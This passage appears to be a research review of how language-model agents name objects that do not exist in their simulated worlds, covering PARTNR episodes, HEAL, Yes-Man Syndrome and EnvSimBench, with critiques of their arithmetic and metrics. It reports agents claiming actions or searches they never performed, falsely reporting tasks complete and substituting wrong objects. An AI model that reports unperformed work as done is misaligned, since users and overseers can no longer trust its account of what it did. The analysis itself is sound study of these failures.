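In the experiment, silent agents finished with an OC of 0.92, since each had to search the house for itself. With costed messages, OC was 0.67, BC was 0.51, and the reported gap was −0.15. Excluding mentions of things neither agent had seen changed the gap to +0.19. With free messages, the same exclusion changed the gap from −0.05 to +0.06.

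### Less duplicated work, fewer completed tasks

Talking almost eliminated duplicated choices. The researchers measured how often the two agents chose the same action on the same target at moments when both were choosing a new action.

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tasks completed | Average share of task done | Duplicated choices | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0 |
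| Costed | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| Costed, encouraged | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.000 | 4.2 |
| Free | 0.412 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 19.2 |

When a message takes up a turn, part of the fall in duplication is automatic, because an agent that uses its turn to send a message cannot duplicate its partner's errand. Duplication also fell a lot when messages did not take up a turn, and this explanation doesn't apply there because every response still includes an action.

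Success was lower when agents sent messages that used up turns than when they were silent, and it fell further when messages used no turns. Lost turns therefore don't seem to be the only reason talking hurt. The other models also did worse when messages used up turns than in silence, by 0.368 for Haiku and 0.050 for Mistral Large.

Some of the arithmetic does not work, however. The table is supposed to cover 80 episodes, after the researchers dropped 20 that had not ended properly in at least one talking condition. But 0.706 of 80 is 56.5 episodes, and three of the other four rates don't give whole numbers either. All five fit 51 episodes exactly, as 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes. If 51 is correct, the headline fall is nine episodes. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also report p < 0.01 for all three models, but for Mistral Large, a fall of 0.050 over 80 episodes is a net loss of four. Even if talking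 had turned four successes into failures and no failures into successes, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

I still expect the drop for Sonnet to be real, because all four talking conditions came out below the silent one. Excluding the talking episodes that failed to end probably makes the talking agents look better than they were, if it has any effect.

### The kettle in episode 315

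Episode 315 is the paper's main example of how talk goes wrong. The agents' task is to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, one after the other, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. The agents had free messages.

At step 1, the robot announced that the kettle was in the entryway, while the humanoid reported that it could not find a kettle in the kitchen. At step 2, the humanoid accepted the robot's announcement and moved on to the lamp, but the robot reported that it had not been able to move the kettle, because it did not know the kettle's exact name or location. The humanoid then told the robot that the kettle had already been moved. By step 5, the robot agreed.

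The robot had told the truth about its own failed action, but its partner persuaded it otherwise by repeating the robot's earlier mistake. The agents then skipped the lamp and the backpack, which they said they could not find. Much later, the humanoid reported that it had fetched the kettle from the entryway and was putting it on a chair. The episode ran out of steps before the agents had completed any of the task.

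The first announcement may be due to how free messages work. The model writes its message in the same response as its action, before the simulator has returned a result, so any report on that action is a prediction, even if the model words it as something that has already happened. When a message takes a separate turn, the result of the agent's last action is already in the prompt.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür write that the simulator contained no electric kettle at any point in the episode. I doubt that, because silent agents scored 0.833, or five out of six, on the same task. The instruction naturally breaks into six conditions, since each of three objects must reach the entryway and end up on a chair. Two of those conditions need the kettle, so without one the score should have been at most four out of six, or 0.667. The benchmark's design also makes a missing kettle unlikely. Chang, Chhablani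 and colleagues (2025) explain in *PARTNR* that people tried to solve the tasks in the simulator, and the developers removed any task that nobody managed in six attempts. Perhaps the kettle was in the house under a handle that the researchers did not search for.

If there was a kettle, the agents invented an event by treating it as moved when nobody had moved it. The searches look invented too. By step 8, the humanoid claimed to have explored every room for the lamp, but eight steps are too few to search a house. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, people working alone took about 2,460 simulator steps just to pick up their first object.

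### What does "neither" include?

An object that neither agent has seen may be invented, or it may be the object the agents were asked to find. If an agent is instructed to move a lamp, the instruction supports its mention of the lamp. But Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's belief sets leave out the instruction, so the lamp counts as "neither" until one of the agents sees it. Taken literally, however, their rule that a mentioned entity must exist in the scene would mean that all 337 mentions refer to real objects.

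This is more puzzling because the program counted handles, such as lamp_0, while instructions use ordinary words, such as "lamp". An agent can easily guess lamp_0, but a handle with a high number almost certainly comes from the agent's own world graph, which means the agent has seen the object.

In one such case, episode 771, the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. Silent agents completed a third of the task, and talking agents completed all of it. After placing the pineapple, the robot sent a message with four handles: toy_pineapple_0, toy_food_1, counter_68 and kitchen_1. The published breakdown lists two as "sender only" and two as "neither". But the robot had just put the pineapple on that counter, in that kitchen, so the toy food is the only one of the four it could plausibly not have seen. Three steps later, it named the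 two toys and the counter again, and the breakdown lists one of them as "neither".

Both results make sense if the program counted the toys as seen but had no record of rooms and furniture. The alignment figures also support this. With costed messages, BC was 0.51, and it would have been about 0.86 without the unseen mentions. The agents made between four and seven such mentions per episode, depending on whether we divide by 80 episodes or 51. So few extra names could lower BC this much only if the two agents' records together held about six to ten things, far fewer than the rooms and furniture in a house with a counter_68.

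This is an inference from two messages and some averages, and one fact counts against it: Dongre and Hakkani-Tür define their sets to include rooms and furniture. If the inference is right, many of the 337 "unseen" mentions could be of counters and kitchens that the speaker was standing in front of. Anyone with the message logs could check this quickly.

### Mentions in ordinary prose

The count also misses mentions that don't use an object's handle. Agents that could message without penalty sent about three and a half times as many messages as agents that were penalized for messaging, yet the program found fewer mentions in their messages. These agents had mostly stopped using handles and wrote "the lamp" instead, which is why the count includes almost nothing from episode 315.

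To see how much the program had missed, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür gave another model, GPT-4.1-mini, 60 messages with the instruction and both agents' world graphs. The model found 206 mentions, while the program had found 63. The program had caught 73% of the mentions the model found in costed messages, but only 15% in free messages. The share of mentions classed as "neither" rose from 67% to 82%.

The researchers conclude from this that their main figures understate the problem. That follows only if the added mentions are failures, and they note that many of the phrases come from the instruction. A better search for mentions also finds more references to the lamp the agents were sent to fetch, so the "neither" share can rise even if the search finds no more invented objects. The researchers also report no check of the judge model against human readers, and only 11 of the 60 messages came from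 the costed condition.

A more informative count would divide the objects neither agent has seen into those named in the instruction, those in the house that nobody had mentioned, and those not in the house. It would also need to separate plans to look for an object from claims to have found it. Researchers could make most of these distinctions automatically using the simulator's record.

### Did the unseen mentions cause the lost success?

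When the unseen mentions are left out, the alignment gap changes from −0.15 to +0.19. Only the size of the corrected gap is a finding. The change of sign looks like the strongest evidence, but the formula can't give a negative gap once those mentions are removed. The only names that can then enter the receiver's belief set are names of things the sender has seen, and each one either adds to the overlap or changes nothing, like items 7 and 8 in the example.

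The negative gap is a little more informative. If an agent names an object and only later finds it, the object ends up in both belief sets and raises BC. A gap of −0.15 at the end of the episode therefore means many of the named things never entered the sender's record. The sender may have invented them, or they may have been rooms and furniture that the record left out.

Recalculating a measure does not change what happened in the house. To show that unseen mentions make the agents fail, someone would have to remove those mentions from the messages before delivery and run the same tasks again. Comparing episodes with many and few such mentions would give weaker but still useful evidence. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report neither test. Episode 771 does show that agents can succeed despite mentions in this class, however we interpret them.

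The outcome figures suggest another cause. A completed task scores 1, so we can work out how far the agents got on the tasks they failed. On average, silent agents had done about 17% of a failed task, and agents with costed messages about 40%. Talking agents seem to have got well into their tasks and then failed to finish. This fits several logs in which Dongre and Hakkani-Tür saw one agent report that a phase was complete, the other confirm it, and both stop. In the silent versions of the same episodes, the agents carried on and finished. A false report of completion can cause this failure even if every object in the message is real and both agents have seen it.

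When messages were free and agents were encouraged to talk, they completed only about 3% of the work in the tasks they failed. Those episodes must have gone wrong early, as episode 315 did.

Newer work on the same benchmark makes it less likely that accurate mentions alone would fix the agents' failures. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, agents in the same room automatically received each other's knowledge of objects, without errors or delay. Across four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2, this cut the number of steps by up to 25% but hardly changed the success rate. The weakest model did worst when it received this knowledge but could not see what its partner was doing. The agents sent no messages, so the study cannot show the effect of false mentions.

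Nor does talking always lower success. Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, added messages to PARTNR and compared silent agents with several kinds of talking ones. These are the shares of tasks completed for three of their arrangements:

| Model | Silent | Discussion at the start only | Talk at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
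| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Talking greatly reduced the smallest Llama's performance, made little difference to Gemma's when it could talk at any time, and improved Qwen's. Zhou and colleagues then had each model analyze its own failed episodes and write general rules from them, and trained it on successful episodes that followed the rules. One rule was to keep an accurate record of objects' locations and states. After training, Qwen completed 74% of the tasks while talking, and the larger Llama completed 75%. The smallest Llama completed 57%, still less than it had completed without talking.

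Zhou and colleagues did not count mentions of unseen objects, so we can't tell whether Qwen did better because it made fewer of them. Nobody seems to have repeated the four-way count on a model from 2025 or 2026. The two-thirds figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and is subject to the doubts above. Today's strongest models may do much better.

### Do partners correct each other?

An invented object would matter less if the partner usually questioned it. Chang and colleagues found that a robot run by a language model completed 91% of tasks with a human partner, against 73% when a second model played the human. They attribute the difference to people's ability to adapt to the model's mistakes. But the robot did only 16% of the work when paired with a person, and people working alone completed 93% of tasks, so the completion rate may have been higher because the person did most of the work.

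Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied repair between models directly, in a trading game instead of a house. Two agents buy resources such as wood, stone and gold from a shared supply, and each has private projects that need particular combinations. They exchange up to five messages each, then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing. A game lasts four rounds. The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

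Talking helped a lot here. When the agents' interests conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63% of the best possible joint reward, while silent pairs earned 18%. The difference from PARTNR makes sense because a silent trader has no way to discover its partner's projects before ordering, whereas a silent household agent can find the cup by searching.

The objects in the game exist, but agents can lose track of what a name refers to. In one game, an agent wrote that project_c needed two stone, and its partner replied that project_c needed five gold. Both were right, because each had a private project called project_c. Although both had been told in the prompt that the other party's projects were different, neither realized that the name referred to two different projects, and they spent the round disputing the rules.

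In another game, one agent proposed a split based on a mistaken idea of what its partner's project required, but the partner gave the correct requirements and suggested new quantities. The first agent accepted, and they reached the best joint result.

Yao and colleagues used judge models to label all 2,880 rounds. The agents' assumptions about the game stayed incompatible in 21% of rounds, and the judge models labeled a successful repair in 24%. These figures would mean that agents fixed about half of their misunderstandings, but the repair label is unreliable. In a sample of 40 rounds, the judge models labeled repairs in 40%, while human readers found them in only 15%. If the judge models overcounted at the same rate in all rounds, the real figure would be closer to 9% of rounds, or fewer than a third of the misunderstandings. This is only a rough guess because the sample is so small.

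The judge found repairs in 30% of the rounds with the best possible outcome and in 1% of the rounds that the agents lost by ordering too much. An exchange counts as a repair only if the agents improved their shared understanding, which already makes such losses less likely, so we can't conclude from this difference that repair prevents them.

These agents also had an easier job than the household pair in episode 315. When a trader corrects a mistake about its own project, it has the answer in its prompt, and its partner has no competing evidence. In episode 315, neither agent had seen the kettle, so the humanoid had only the robot's two contradictory messages to rely on, and it trusted the wrong one. The game also announces the result of every round. After losing a round to excessive orders, the agents repeated the same orders less than 1% of the time.

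Yao and colleagues also ran 120 games in which both agents' prompts listed everyone's projects. For the pair of models they tested, incompatible assumptions fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1%. Yet the agents reached the best joint result no more often than before (50% versus 53%), and they broke their agreements almost as often. In one of the original games, an agent proposed taking eight wood and leaving two for its partner, who accepted. When ordering, the first agent worked out its needs from scratch and bought all ten. The partner bought its two, and both got nothing.

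## What happens when an instruction names something that is missing?

Some of the unseen objects the PARTNR agents mentioned came from their instructions, which told them to fetch a lamp that neither had found yet. That lamp was probably somewhere in the house, but people also ask for things that aren't there. If a user in a house without a dishwasher tells an agent to put the knives in the dishwasher, and the agent replies "I'll load them into the dishwasher", the agent repeats the user's false reference.

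An agent could often catch the mistake, because its input includes a list of the objects around it. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) built 2,574 prompts in which the task and the list do not match, and gave them to 12 language models. The models often set goals for objects that were not on the list. When they avoided those objects, they often used the wrong ones instead.

### Four kinds of mismatch

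The tasks came from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The model received a task in ordinary language and a list of the objects in the scene with their possible states. It had to return a formal goal specifying an object's final state (the washing machine is on) or a relation between two objects (the soap is inside the washing machine). In a full system, other programs would turn this goal into movements.

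Chakraborty and colleagues changed either the task or the list. Their paper prints an example of each change:

| Change | Task | Objects on the list | Part of the model's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| distractor added to the task | put books on the shelf without bumping into the printer | two books, shelf | do not touch the printer |
| needed object removed | put the books into the carton | floor, shelf, carton | two books inside the carton |
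| objects renamed | leave the soap in the bucket, and put the bucket next to the sink | detergent, pail, basin | bucket next to the basin, detergent inside the pail |
| scene with none of the needed objects | put the book on the shelf | scanner, table, floor | book on the shelf |

In the second example, the task included the word "books", so the model made up two and gave each an identifier in the simulator's style. The printer is a less convincing case. A robot automatically meets the goal of not touching a printer if there isn't one, so this goal would not make the robot search for anything. Chakraborty and colleagues still count the printer as a hallucination.

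### How often models named the missing objects

The researchers used two measures that other groups had developed for image descriptions:

- **CHAIR** is the number of absent objects the output mentions, divided by the number of all objects it mentions.
- **POPE** is the number of planted absences the output mentions, divided by the number of planted absences checked.

Suppose a task needs a washing machine, soap and a shirt, and the scene has none of them. If the model's goal mentions the washing machine and a table that is in the scene, CHAIR is 1/2 and POPE is 1/3. If the goal also mentions a chair that is in the scene, CHAIR falls to 1/3 even though the model has invented the same number of objects, while POPE stays at 1/3.

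These are some of the results, in percent. "Contradictory" means a scene with none of the needed objects.

| Model | VirtualHome, normal (CHAIR) | VirtualHome, contradictory (CHAIR) | VirtualHome, contradictory (POPE) | BEHAVIOR, contradictory (CHAIR) | BEHAVIOR, contradictory (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 36.8 | 60.9 | 31.9 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 14.4 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
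| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 6.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 52.6 | 66.8 | 73.1 | 19.7 |

In normal BEHAVIOR scenes, CHAIR was below 2% for every model. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the lower rates in BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome to simpler tasks, which describe direct movements such as putting a modem under a table. For a VirtualHome task such as writing an email, the model must infer that it needs a computer and a keyboard, and it may add objects that the scene lacks.

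In BEHAVIOR, Gemma mentioned only a fifth of the missing objects, yet these made up almost three quarters of everything it mentioned. That would happen if it returned many empty goals and filled the rest mostly with missing objects. On CHAIR alone, Gemma seems to do worse in BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome, but it does much better on POPE.

In VirtualHome, the stronger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) made few errors when scenes contained distractors, with CHAIR below 3%. When a needed object was removed, CHAIR was 7.6% for GPT-4o and 16.6% for Claude. Claude did slightly worse with the object missing than in contradictory scenes.

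### Should a synonym count?

Chakraborty and colleagues also count it as a hallucination when the list contains a pail and the model writes "bucket". They conclude that renaming caused the fewest hallucinations overall. That holds for most of the smaller models, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in VirtualHome, renaming gave the highest CHAIR score of the four changes, at 31.0%. Claude's apparent performance therefore depends heavily on whether synonyms count as hallucinations.

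The strict rule makes sense for a formal goal, because a simulator that lists only pail_1 can't find bucket_1. In speech, a synonym is not a grounding failure, as when A called the cup "the mug". But some of GPT-4o's replacements aren't true synonyms, since someone who asks for soap may not want detergent.

Models can learn the names an environment uses if the environment rejects wrong ones. Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone*, tested this in AdventureGame, a text game in which the player moves objects around a house. In some games they replaced ordinary words with made-up ones, such as "decte" for a book and "stord" for a shelf. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed all 16 games in which three objects and one verb were renamed, and 15 of the 16 in which every object, room and action was renamed. Llama 3.1 8B completed none of the first set and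 one of the second. Models in AdventureGame got a reply after every command, whereas those in HEAL had to produce the whole goal at once.

### Turning on the shower

A model can avoid every absent object and still get the task badly wrong. When the task was to turn on a washing machine and the scene contained only a bathroom and a shower, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. The shower was on the list, so this output gets a perfect score on both measures. When the task was to pick up a cat and stroke it, the model wrote that there was no cat and that it could not meet the goal, then set a new goal of picking up a pair of trousers.

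Such substitutions seem to have been common. In contradictory VirtualHome scenes, about 63% of the objects GPT-4o mentioned were on the list, even though the list contained nothing the task needed. Some of those mentions may have referred to the agent itself, but many must have referred to irrelevant objects.

Chakraborty and colleagues also counted how many of the outputs that mentioned no absent objects were empty goals or refusals. In contradictory VirtualHome scenes, the share was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% for Llama 3.3 70B. The rest of these outputs set goals for whatever was available. When only one needed object was missing, the share of empty goals and refusals fell to 20%, 6% and 7%, respectively.

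The researchers treat a 100% refusal rate as ideal in both conditions, which is too strict when only one object is missing. If there is no soap, a robot can still load the washing machine and report that it found none. Many of the outputs they count as failures to refuse may have been reasonable partial plans.

Robots can also act as if a missing object were present, without mentioning it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a trained robot controller that still reached for the usual position of the salad dressing after researchers had removed it. The controller made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters, so it was probably repeating a learned motion rather than relying on the user's instruction.

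### From formal goals to speech

HEAL scores formal goals, so its percentages don't measure how often models make false statements in conversation. The format gives models no natural way to ask a question or express doubt. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes declined in words, while other models returned an empty goal at best. A model that could talk to the user might ask about the washing machine more often than it leaves a goal blank in this format.

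But some errors would be worse in speech. A planner can safely output an empty goal, but a user who gets no explanation still believes that there is a washing machine. Including the printer is harmless in a formal goal, but it becomes a false reference if the agent says it will be careful not to bump into the printer. And if an agent turns on the shower and reports "Done", the user will reasonably conclude that the washing machine is running, though the agent has mentioned no object.

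Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) used a test closer to conversation in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*. They showed models 1,250 photographs from robot datasets and gave them 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Of these instructions, 1,250 named an object that was not in the picture, such as a rubber duck. The model had to describe what it would do, and another model judged whether it had abstained. Refusing, asking a question and offering to look for the object first all counted as abstaining. The judge agreed with human readers on 97.5% of a sample of 200 replies.

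| Model | Share of missing-object instructions on which it abstained |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% |

The problem therefore persisted in the models of early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have had an advantage, because Yeke and colleagues also used it to decide which objects were absent from each photograph.

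GPT-5.4's failures across all types of instruction included 430 replies that invented a target and 90 that chose a lookalike, such as a toy apple in place of a real one. In one of the 430, it described picking up a red card beside a box and handing it over, but there was no card. Yeke and colleagues also list as failures 287 replies in which GPT-5.4 planned to search for the object and then use it, for example by scanning a desk for a note. These are hard to call failures, especially since the judge's instructions count an offer to look for a missing mug as abstaining. Even if all 287 were good answers to missing-object instructions, GPT-5.4 would have responded well to only a third of those instructions.

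GPT-5.4 Mini abstained less often when it reasoned more, declining 12.7% of missing-object instructions without extra reasoning and 4.6% at the highest setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse with reasoning in HEAL. Its score on CHAIR, a measure of object hallucination, was 36.0% with reasoning and 18.4% without in contradictory VirtualHome scenes. Yeke and colleagues suspect that the models use the extra reasoning to construct workarounds.

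The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. The original prompt asked for concise, action-oriented replies and did not mention that the robot could decline. When Yeke and colleagues added a list of situations in which it should abstain, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate over all types of instruction rose from 15% to 88%, and that of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 rose from 18% to 91%. However, the correct response to every instruction in the test is to abstain, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. Before concluding that the models had only needed permission to decline, we would also need to know how often the new prompt makes them refuse sensible requests.

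### When nothing is missing

Current models rarely seem to invent objects when everything a task calls for is on the list of available objects. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. They specified the available objects and actions and told the models to use nothing else. Invented objects and actions together made up a "small but notable portion" of the errors that would have stopped a plan. More often, the plan had the agent pick up a second object when it could hold only one, such as grabbing an egg while carrying a bowl.

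No model produced more than 17 error-free plans out of 100. Some plans ran to the end but were unsafe, for example because the agent cut raw chicken and then salad on the same unwashed board. Every object in such a plan is real, so checking for false references would not catch the mistake. When Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 to check the state of the kitchen before each step, its error-free plans rose from 13 to 54. They had also raised its reasoning effort for that test, so the prompt may not explain all of the increase.

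### Refuse, ask or search?

The models in HEAL could safely refuse because they had a complete list. Under partial observability, an object the agent has not observed may be in the next room. In the house with the closed door, agent A has seen only the kitchen, and the kettle is behind the door. If A refuses a user's request to fill the kettle, it gives up on a task it could have completed.

| Instruction | What A has to go on | A better reply |
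|---|---|---|
| "Fill the kettle." | no kettle in the kitchen, one room unopened | "I haven't seen a kettle yet. I'll look in the next room." |
| "Fill the kettle." | the same, but the door is locked | "I can't get into the next room. Could there be a kettle in there?" |
| "Turn off the stove." | A has seen every room, and none has a stove | "I've looked in every room and can't find a stove." |
| "Wash the mug." | one cup, nothing called a mug | "I'll wash the cup on the table." |

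Searching is best when there are places left to look and looking is easy and safe. Asking is better when the user probably knows the answer, when a search would take a lot of effort, or when the wrong choice would do harm. An agent may suggest a substitute, but it should do so before using one. The cup in the last row is an exception because it is almost certainly what the user meant.

*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents search enough before they report that something is missing. The agent starts somewhere in a scanned building and must go to a particular room, look for an object and report whether it is there. In half the tasks, the researchers changed the instruction to name a plausible object that the room does not contain. Their own system combines a trained navigator, which finds the room, with a language model that directs the search inside it. With GPT-4o,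 the system reached the right room in 62.6% of tasks, and in 41.4% of all tasks it also gave the correct answer. Even when it reached the right room, then, it answered correctly only about two thirds of the time, compared with about half for always giving the same answer.

Agents can also report a real object as missing. Su and colleagues examined such mistakes in a version of their system that used GPT-3.5, and found that the agent had never reached the right room in 56% of cases. An agent that has been searching the lounge is wrong to report "There is no plate in the kitchen." Saying "I haven't found a plate" is safer, and adding where it looked is better still.

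How long to search depends on how reliable the user is. Let p be the probability that the object is in the room before the search, and c the share of possible places that the agent has checked. If all places are equally likely and the agent never overlooks the object, the probability that the object is still there after an unsuccessful search is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The system with GPT-3.5 saw on average 82% of the objects in the room. In the benchmark, half the instructions name an object that is missing, so if the agent hasn't found the object after seeing that much, there is about a 15% chance that it is in the room. Su and colleagues cite a study in which people misremembered an object's location about one time in seven. If instructions are wrong only that often, the chance is 52%, and the agent should keep looking. Agents trained on a benchmark where half the instructions are wrong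 may therefore learn to give up too early in ordinary homes.

Models differ in how well they search. In the harder ordinary games of AdventureGame, every object exists, but the ones the player needs start in closed cupboards and other containers. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 14 of 16 games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13, GPT-4o 7 and Llama 3.1 8B none. A person who played five games of each kind completed them all. Jordan and colleagues describe a run in which the model did not explore enough to find the table, so it put the objects on a side table instead, a mistake that most models made. Like the shower, the side table existed but was not what the instruction asked for.

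Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, argue more generally that agents act on assumptions when they could check. In their example, an agent orders everything in a user's online shopping cart without noticing that three items were already there. Of 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini in ALFWorld, a text-based household, they found 8 in which the agent had not seen all the objects it needed and 20 in which it had overlooked something it had seen. The second figure is probably too high, because their script counts a run as an oversight whenever the agent has seen the objects but fails to pick them up, treat them or deliver them, whatever the reason.

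Their remedy is a second model that gathers facts from the environment before the agent acts. It raised GPT-5-mini's successes in ALFWorld from 77 to 85 of 109 tasks, whereas having the agent criticize its own proposed actions lowered them to 68. On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, completion rose from 42.0% to 62.6%. Most of that gain came from a prompt to explore first and read the actual contents instead of guessing, which alone raised completion to 60.4%.

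Sometimes an object the user names exists but is missing from the agent's record. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a wheelchair robot that checks whether a requested object is in its record of the world. If the object is missing, the robot tells the user and may suggest moving the wheelchair so that its camera can detect the object. If that doesn't work, the language model adds the object to the record. This lets the user correct the record when the camera misses something, but if the user is mistaken, the record now contains an object that does not exist, and later checks against the record would not catch the error.

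## Why does a language model name things its world lacks?

An agent that sends a player to a cave that doesn't exist and an agent that agrees to load a dishwasher that doesn't exist make similar mistakes, but possibly for different reasons. At least six explanations are possible. The prompt may not describe the world, or the model's expectations from training may override what the prompt contains. The model may accept the assumptions in a request, lose track of where a claim came from, or continue the exchange as if it were a story. Training may also have rewarded it for guessing.

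Several of these causes can operate at once, and they need different remedies. Experiments provide good evidence for the effect of missing information. For expectations, premises and rewards, researchers have documented the errors or the incentives but have not isolated the cause. The explanations based on lost sources and fiction are still mostly conjecture.

### Nothing in the prompt

If a prompt places an agent in a kitchen and lists no objects, the model will probably mention things that kitchens in texts usually contain, such as a stove. Most kitchens have stoves, so the guess will often be right, and then nobody will notice that the agent had no basis for it.

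The agents on the empty grid fit this account, but that experiment had no comparison group that received a description of the field. Yao and colleagues' trading game included such a comparison, and incompatible assumptions almost disappeared once both agents' prompts listed everyone's projects. HEAL's results also fit the account, since the stronger models rarely named absent objects when the list contained what the task needed.

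These comparisons show that missing information leads to errors, but not that the model fills in objects typical of the setting. To test that, researchers could tell one agent only that it is in a kitchen and another only that it is in a stable. If the model draws the objects from typical texts about each setting, the first agent should invent stoves and the second saddles, and both should stop once the prompt contains a full inventory. Any invented objects that still appear after that would need a different explanation.

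### Expectations that override the prompt

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested whether language models could stand in for the software that runs an agent's environment. Each of the 400 test items contained the complete current state, a command such as marking a task as completed, and the program code that would carry out the command. The model had to predict the program's reply and every change to the state. The researchers then compared the prediction with what the real program had done. Some of the errors contradicted facts in the prompt:

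| Command | What was true | What models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| mark task T-002 as completed | the task was "in progress" | DeepSeek-V3.2: it is already completed; Gemini 3.1 Pro: it depends on something unfinished; MiniMax-M2.7: there is no such task |
| analyze Toyota's stock | the command named one stock | DeepSeek-V3.2: results for Toyota and also for Sony |
| add three wildlife observations | the coordinates were valid and the times were over 11 days apart | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5: the latitudes are invalid; DeepSeek-V3.2: the entries are duplicates from within one minute |

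Liu and colleagues infer that knowledge from training overrode the state the model was given. For example, task software often refuses to complete a task twice, so a model might predict that refusal without using the task's actual status. Sony is the closest case to an invented object, and it often appears with Toyota in lists of Japanese companies. But the example shows only that the command did not name Sony. If the stored data listed Sony as another Japanese stock, the model may have read the command too broadly.

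The explanation does not fit the latitudes well. One of the rejected values was 38.75, an ordinary latitude, so general knowledge should have favored accepting it. Three models made the same mistake, which suggests that something in the code misled them all. A command to return a piece of equipment gives better evidence of shared expectations. Four models gave the equipment the same new status, which sounded right but did not appear in the code.

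The benchmark's overall scores do not measure how often models follow their expectations instead of the state they were given. When a command required changes, the models predicted the whole new state correctly in only 10% to 23% of items. But among the failures with at least three changes, about a quarter involved values such as the exact clock time, which no model could have worked out from the prompt. When nothing needed to change, accuracy was 99% or 100%. Turning on the models' reasoning modes made little difference for most of them. Overall accuracy ranged from 32.5% to 42.3% without reasoning and from 39.0% to 43.5% with it.

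Renaming would help to separate errors caused by expectations from errors caused by misreading the code. If the word "task" makes the model assume the usual rules of task software, replacing it with a made-up word should remove the false "already completed", whereas an error in following the code should remain. Strong models could work with the made-up vocabulary in AdventureGame, but that result doesn't show whether renaming removes this kind of error.

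An exploratory forum post, *Entity recognition as a selective modulator*, describes the reverse experiment, which adds a famous name to the prompt. The name was Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary, whom New York's health authorities kept in quarantine. Adding her name to laboratory results moved isolation or quarantine to the top of Llama 3.1's list of public health measures, whatever the results were. This is closer to causal evidence than the *EnvSimBench* cases, because the name is what changed. But it covers only one name and one family of models, and the post calls for more experiments.

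### Premises in the request

People who ask someone to put the knives in the dishwasher usually have a dishwasher. A model trained on human text can learn this pattern, so a request that takes an object for granted makes the model more likely to mention that object again. Accommodation is the counterpart in human listeners. Training on human ratings may strengthen the model's tendency, because raters prefer responses that agree with them, according to research summarized in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

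The tests with missing objects showed that models often go along with requests involving those objects. Unusual objects are particularly informative because the scene does not suggest them. GPT-5.4 described picking up a red card beside a box, and nothing about boxes makes a red card likely, so the card almost certainly came from the instruction. However, an instruction to pick up a card both mentions the card and presupposes that it is there, and either could have led the model to name it.

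Two prompts about the same photograph, one with no red card in it, would separate these causes. A tester could ask the model "Is there a red card?" and then, in a fresh conversation, tell it "Pick up the red card." If the model answers no to the question but agrees to the command, the command's assumption that there is a card made the difference. If it gets both wrong, it has probably misread the photograph or been misled by the mere mention of a card.

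Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the closest experiment, which examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user asked for help with a hard math problem and included a wrong hint. The model sometimes worked backwards from the hint, making up intermediate steps that led to it, so the hint changed its stated reasons as well as its answer. If a user mentions a dishwasher that isn't there, an agent might similarly invent a memory of seeing it, but Anthropic did not test this.

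An agent is often reasonable to accept the premise of a request. If it is asked to fill the kettle in a house with an unopened room, the request is decent evidence that there is a kettle. The agent goes wrong when it reports that it has found the kettle when it hasn't.

### Claims without a source

"There is a cup on the table" might be a line from the simulator, a message from a partner or a guess the agent made ten steps ago. All three appear in the prompt as text. Many programs attach a label, such as the sender's name, but a summary can easily repeat the claim without its label. The model then can't tell whether the claim was a guess or an observation.

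The hidden treasure on the grid and the mailing list in the AI Village fit this pattern. But these are individual cases, and in one case from the village, Claude Opus 4.1 described a charity as using a tool even though the charity's rejection was still in the model's prompt.

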